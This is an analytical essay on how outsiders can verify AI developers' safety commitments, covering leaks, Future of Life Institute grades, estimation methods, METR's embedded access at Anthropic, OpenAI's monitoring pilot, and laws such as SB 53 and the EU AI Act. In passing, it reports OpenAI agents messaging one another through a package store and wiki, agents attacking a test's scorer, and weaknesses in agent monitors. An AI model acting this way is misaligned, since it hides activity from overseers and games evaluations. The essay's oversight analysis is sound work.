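The Future of Life Institute uses this uneven evidence to grade companies. One of its indicators, which covers whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear, considers "patterns of safety information leaking externally". Its notes on best practice describe a company that has few public leaks because "issues are addressed internally". This standard therefore favours companies with fewer leaks.

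A company with frightened staff will also have few leaks. The Future of Life Institute partly accounts for this by considering how companies use secrecy agreements. It also recommends an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. An honest survey would distinguish a healthy company from one whose staff are afraid much better than a count of leaks would.

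The institute treats missing information about whistleblowing policies in the opposite way. It scores 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10, and gives 0 where it finds no information. Google has no public policy but averaged 5.6, close to Anthropic's 5.7, because it described its arrangements in the institute's survey. DeepSeek and Z.ai averaged 0.

Scoring a gap as zero is a reasonable way to measure openness, since a company can raise its score by publishing more, but it is a poor estimate of what the company does. Suppose a policy has ten features, and outsiders can see only five, which each score 8 out of 10. Counting the other five as zero gives an average of 4, but the true average could be anything from 4 to 9. The zeros that Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 16 companies for weight security have the same problem. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish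 from poor safety work.

The absence of known leaks has not earned any company a good grade from the Future of Life Institute. The institute found no public record of leaks, whistleblower cases or disputes over secrecy agreements at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and all three received an F for governance and accountability in its AI Safety Index. DeepSeek and Z.ai had each received a D in the December 2025 edition, so their grades fell without any leak on record. The panel of reviewers had also changed, which may account for some of the drop.

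The index also shows that an absence of reported incidents can mean little. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and noted that it knew of no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at OpenAI since the summer of 2025. By 3 June, the company's agents had been leaving one another messages in its package store for three weeks and had started to use the German wiki, but none of this was public. The same edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, which covers how companies test their models. The reviewers may have judged those tests correctly, but they could not have known what was happening during training.

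### Estimating what stays hidden

One way to measure what stays hidden is to study companies that come under unusually close scrutiny. Dyck and colleagues used this approach to estimate that normal scrutiny catches only about a third of corporate frauds. They studied the other clients of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had to find new auditors after the Enron scandal in late 2001 and faced much closer scrutiny than the rest of the market.

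The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. (The researchers use "fraud" loosely, since many of the cases were allegations that companies settled out of court.) The estimate is then a simple ratio:

detection probability = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

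For example, if 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former Andersen clients turned out to have committed fraud, ordinary scrutiny would be catching one fraud in three.

This works only under two assumptions. The first is that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients had been more fraudulent. The second is that the extra scrutiny caught every fraud among those clients. It probably didn't, which would make the estimated detection rate too high. If the scrutiny caught only 80% of the frauds, an estimated rate of 33% would really be about 26%.

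The estimates ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors detected to 52% for cases where the US securities regulator acted. The overall estimate of about a third (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%) combines auditor-detected fraud with corrections to published accounts, because new auditors were most likely to find these. In a repeat of the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

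The estimated detection rate for securities fraud was 47% at large companies but 29% at smaller ones. The researchers think this is because lawyers have less to gain from suing a company with little money. A small AI developer may likewise attract fewer reporters than a large one, regardless of how it behaves.

The attack on Hugging Face brought much more scrutiny to OpenAI than to other developers, but it isn't a similar opportunity because OpenAI's own conduct caused that scrutiny, which violates the first assumption. If outsiders then found three times as many breaches at OpenAI as elsewhere, normal scrutiny might catch only a third of breaches, or OpenAI might commit three times as many.

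The fault in Irregular's tests would be a better starting point, because a supplier caused it. Developers that used Irregular had a reason, largely unrelated to their own conduct, to search their old records. Researchers could compare what these developers found with the record of developers that did not use Irregular. But the companies known to be affected include four of the largest American developers, which leaves few others for comparison. The sample would also be tiny. Even with 2,757 companies, Dyck and colleagues had only 21 auditor-detected frauds to study.

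Biologists use another method, capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake. With two lists of breaches, the estimated total is the product of their lengths divided by the number of breaches on both.

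Suppose the press has exposed 12 breaches, a regulator has found 10, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4, or 30. The two lists together contain 18 different breaches, so about 12 remain hidden.

This estimate requires the two channels to work independently, and they rarely do. If reporters follow up the regulator's cases, the lists overlap too much. With 8 breaches on both, the estimate drops to 15 and only one breach seems to be hidden. The lists overlap too little when employees who go to the regulator avoid the press, and the estimate rises to 120 if only one breach is on both.

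The method also fails when some kinds of breach are harder to find through every channel. For example, there might be 20 breaches of contracts and chatbot rules, of which each of two channels finds half, and 20 breaches of weight security, of which each channel finds one. Each channel's list then has 11 entries. About 5 are on both lists, nearly all of them breaches of contracts or chatbot rules, so the method estimates a total of about 24 when there are really 40. Most of the missing breaches concern weight security. Estimating each kind separately would avoid this, but if each list has only one security breach, it will rarely be the same one, and the formula gives no answer without overlap.

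The existing lists of AI incidents are especially unsuitable for estimating the number of hidden breaches from the overlap between independent lists. OpenAI's September reports covered incidents that were not yet public, so they could not overlap with earlier press reports. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins because a newspaper asked about them, so its confirmation was not independent of the press. At present, any total for hidden breaches at AI developers would be a guess.

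### Whether one breach predicts another

A proven breach might mean that a company is unreliable in general, or only that it is unreliable about that kind of commitment. Which is more likely depends on how much companies differ in how often they break commitments. Suppose half of all developers are careful and break 10% of their commitments, and half are careless and break 40%. The chance that a given developer has broken a given commitment is then 25%. If someone checks one commitment and finds it broken, the chance that the developer is careless rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that it has broken any other given commitment rises to 34%. If every developer broke 25% of its commitments, finding one broken would leave the chance for any other at 25%.

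How the breach came to light also matters. Even a careful developer with 10 commitments has a 65% chance of breaking at least one. If outsiders searched all 10 and learned only that at least one was broken, the chance that the developer is careless would rise to just 60%. Leaks are closer to such a search than to a check of one commitment picked in advance, since nobody chooses which commitment a leak will concern.

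The best evidence that a company is generally unreliable would be a cause that affects several commitments at once. At OpenAI, that cause may be a preference for speed. Different sources say its leaders put speed first when they set GPT-4o's launch date and when they answered the emails about poor monitoring. Several people told Reuters much the same about security. These are different kinds of commitment, and the accounts cover several years. However, people who lose an argument with their managers are more likely to talk to reporters than people who win one, and OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra when its tests went badly.

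A breach that comes from one team or one document is weaker evidence about the rest of a company. The files that Anthropic exposed through its blog software plausibly reflect a problem limited to one part of the company, but confirming that would take evidence that Anthropic kept its other commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are weaker evidence for the general view than they first seem. Anthropic came first in five of the six categories, and Mistral received an F in five, but the same panel graded companies across categories, and a company that publishes little loses marks in most of them. The gaps are smaller in the category for current harms, which relies partly on tests of the models. Z.ai received a C- there, not far below OpenAI's C, despite an F for risk assessment.

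To test properly whether developers that break one commitment are more likely to break others, researchers would have to choose a set of commitments in advance and check all of them at several developers. A single leak would justify wider suspicion if breaches clustered at the same developers, but not if they were scattered at random. No one appears to have run this test on AI developers.

A false denial affects how far the public should believe a company on any subject. Microsoft's spokesman may have believed his denial about GPT-4 in India, but it was wrong, which is a reason to want more than Microsoft's word about its other commitments. This matters most for weight security, where the public usually has little other evidence.

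## Whether outside assessors and legal duties reach what leaks miss

An embedded evaluator, who has nearly an employee's access, can ask for a record instead of waiting for someone to leak it, and can tell the public which commitments they checked. That makes a clean result much stronger evidence of compliance than an absence of leaks. Suppose, as before, that companies break 30% of their commitments. If leaks expose only 5% of breaches, a commitment with no leak still has a 29% chance of having been broken. If an assessor who would find and publish 70% of breaches checks the commitment and reports nothing wrong, the chance falls to about 11%.

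### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions.

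Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic's staff therefore have at least one group of outsiders they can safely talk to, which the researchers OpenAI dismissed that month say they lacked.

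Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
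- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. Only METR is in it.

The need for approval could greatly reduce what the public learns from the first tier. If a company let evaluators publish only half their unfavourable findings, the 70% in the example above would drop to 35%. A commitment with no published breach would then still have about a 22% chance of being broken.

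Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures are off limits. The exclusion for legal privilege could matter after an incident, because a company's lawyers often run the investigation and their findings may then be privileged.

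Anthropic has withheld architectures because they might leak, and this has narrowed outside assessment, which was meant to make the public less dependent on leaks. METR could not settle a dispute about an Anthropic model like the one over the design of OpenAI's Astra. It could test how well the model reasons without writing anything down, but it would struggle to establish whether the architecture was responsible.

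The company has some reason to be cautious. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Still, in the simple model of leaking used earlier, six more people add little risk. If 30 employees know a design and each has a 0.05% chance of leaking it in a year, adding six people raises the yearly chance of a leak from 1.5% to 1.8%. Even if each of the six were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, the yearly chance would be only about 4.4%.

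METR's terms are better than those the companies first wanted. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

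### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's first large report on Anthropic after the announcement came from an earlier project, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said the work began well before the embedding and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The October terms limit redaction more tightly, so the redactions in this report are poor evidence of how those terms will work.

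METR's staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October, investigating how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. A large speedup could let dangerous abilities appear before anyone has prepared safeguards. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its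 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

This judgement rested only partly on the benchmark figures. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The full report METR submitted was about 100 pages long, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted even the detailed description of the data METR had seen, though METR could publish a summary of it.

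METR's report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reported that it saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but readers can't tell from the report what it examined to reach that view. The missing details matter because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

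McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic would have had a commercial motive to redact the same passages even if it had no safety concern, so outsiders can't tell which consideration decided each case.

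The redacted material differs somewhat from the material that rarely leaks. Leaks have revealed little about test results and internal deployment, but METR published information about both. Its assessment used benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, identified in the report only as Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October. Outsiders could not have learned those dates from Anthropic's launches.

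Anthropic mainly removed information about how it improves its models. Such information rarely leaks, but the article about Astra's design shows that it can. METR's question did not cover the security of model weights, the subject the public knows least about, so the assessment added nothing on it.

The scores also came from Anthropic's own records. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models to try them itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that anyone verifying an evaluation must confirm that the right model was tested. METR had to trust Anthropic about which model was tested, although false scores would have had to be consistent with the interviews and the other internal data to go unnoticed.

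### Two findings that bear on commitments

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with the private one METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

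The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had by then passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

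A leaked copy of the private report would have revealed the same difference in wording, but none of the 200 or more employees allowed to read the unredacted text appears to have leaked it. An employee who noticed the difference might not have thought it worth risking their job, and a reporter might not have seen why 1.97 mattered. METR's staff had permission to compare the versions and knew what the threshold meant.

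Leaks have shown almost nothing about resources for safety work. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so the cancellation doesn't imply a bad result, but it left the public without an outside figure. Like every signatory of the Seoul commitments, Anthropic has promised "sufficient resources" for its framework, and the check could have made that promise more concrete.

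Scher and Thiergart describe a possible, more thorough check in which a data centre would keep a register of everything its chips had done, and an inspector would re-run a sample to see whether the register was accurate. They think most such methods need years of development, although giving inspectors generous access can often substitute for the technology. A company that wanted to prove it had kept a computing pledge could start by showing an assessor its internal allocation records.

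### Size and independence

METR staffed the November assessment with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks. A team that small can study one question in some depth, but it couldn't also review weight security, testing schedules and every internal use of a model. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the best informed on the subject, helped with data and met the team often. Their help let METR cover more ground, but it also made METR rely on people at the company to tell it what to look at. The six people now embedded are an improvement, but they are still a very small team for a company that trains several leading models in half a year.

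A more serious doubt, which CNA reports experts share, is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors. Under Anthropic's stated criteria, evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donors fund METR and that it takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models and free tokens. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to lose the free tokens.

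METR could not replace its access as easily, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. People also move between assessors and developers. One member of the November team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

METR's record is somewhat reassuring. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised its use of a staff survey with too small a sample. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. In the May review, though, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence the report relied on. The right to dispute redactions publicly is therefore a real gain if METR uses it.

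Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement unless a law or contract prevents it. The White House accord that Anthropic and five other companies signed in September includes a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary.

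Developers can let assessors in without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot on the risk that AI agents inside a company might operate outside its control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to the assessors' conclusions. Assessing that risk requires less detail about how a company improves its models, so developers may have had less they wanted to hide.

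### OpenAI's pilot

On 22 October 2026 OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

The three-week exercise found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, as it stood on and before 21 July, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny. This is evidence about OpenAI's practice rather than its rules. The employees had warned in leaked emails that monitoring was poor, but people who try to get past a monitor can establish where it fails. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use. METR has not verified this, so the public has to rely on the company's claim.

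OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company would "imminently" announce continuing collaborations with several companies. Cathedral's planned tests of OpenAI's defences could cover the security of model weights, which METR's assessment of Anthropic did not. How much the public learns will depend on whether Cathedral can publish its findings, including any failures.

### What developers must tell the authorities

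Legal duties apply whether or not a company invites outside assessors. California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a transparency report on a new model by the time they release it. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the report and from their framework. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing those secrets or endangering security, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

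Other information goes only to the state. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal duties aimed directly at internal deployment. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised information each year about the incident reports it receives.

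The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy agency copied a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty to report it under that part of the definition. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

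The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much the definition excludes, since no deaths or injuries were reported. It is arguable whether the attack met the deception condition, because the agents focused mainly on the test's scorer, not OpenAI's monitors.

SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. To enforce this rule, the attorney general has to find out what the company did, perhaps from an employee or an assessor.

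New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers a shorter deadline, requiring them to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. Auditors could reveal whether a company follows its rules if they are allowed to inspect access logs and testing records, but if they read only its policies, they would mostly repeat what is already public. Even a thorough audit may tell the public very little if it is confidential, as the audits in the Meta settlement appear to be.

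The European Union has the broadest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

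The EU's code of practice also covers weight theft better than SB 53 does. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft, even if nobody has been injured. However, a developer can report only a theft it has noticed, and the office has to protect confidential information.

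European law is weaker on internal deployment. The AI Act mainly applies to models placed on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that stage. The Commission may learn how a developer tested a model it later sold, but its power over a model used only by employees in California is much less certain.

### What comes out in court

Lawsuits can expose internal arguments that don't appear on regulators' forms. During discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents, lawyers may obtain emails, drafts and sworn testimony. That is how New Mexico got the messages from Meta's child safety staff.

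The public sees only part of this material. A judge may seal documents, and the lawyers choose which passages to quote. Many cases also settle before witnesses have to explain themselves at trial.

California's suit against OpenAI could reveal more about testing and internal deployment than earlier cases did. A judge can now decide whether OpenAI was right to redact the messages it gave the state, and penalise the company if it disobeys an order to produce more. But the dispute may take years, by which time OpenAI could have replaced the models and safeguards at issue several times.

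Courts also hear only the disputes that someone brings. A parent can sue over what a chatbot told a child, and a former employee can sue over a dismissal. But if a company never learns that someone stole its model weights, or if it skips a test and nobody is harmed, there may be nobody who both knows what happened and has legal standing to sue.

Congress can also demand documents, without waiting for a lawsuit. thezvi relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that lawmakers should want to see METR's full report. A committee could then judge the redactions for itself, though publishing the evidence would raise the same worry about helping competitors.

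The table compares what leaks have shown so far with what the other three channels could show. Embedded evaluators see the underlying records, but the public usually sees only the evaluators' conclusions.

| Kind of commitment | Leaks, to the public | Embedded evaluators, to themselves and partly to the public | Legal reporting, mostly to officials | Courts, to the parties and partly to the public |
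|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules | The rule, and sometimes who approved it | The rule and how well the company enforces it | Little under the laws on severe risks | The rule, objections to it and users' conversations |
| Employment terms | The rule, its approval and some enforcement | The terms, if the company includes them in the review | Complaints from protected employees | The terms and how the company used them |
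| Contracts and resources | Almost nothing so far | Actual spending and computing power, unless the company drops the check | Documents the European Commission demands | Contracts and accounts, if they matter to the case |
| Weight security | Isolated lapses and staff complaints | Who has access, and results of attempted break-ins | In California, thefts that cause death or injury; under the EU code, other serious thefts too | Little, unless someone discovers a theft and sues |
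| Evaluations | Hurried schedules and disputed decisions | Results, methods and missed tests | Summaries to the public; more detail to the Commission on request | Internal results and arguments, often years later |
| Internal deployment | Single decisions and alleged practices | Dates, uses and weaknesses in monitoring | Risk summaries to California, normally every three months | Logs and messages about an incident that led to a suit |
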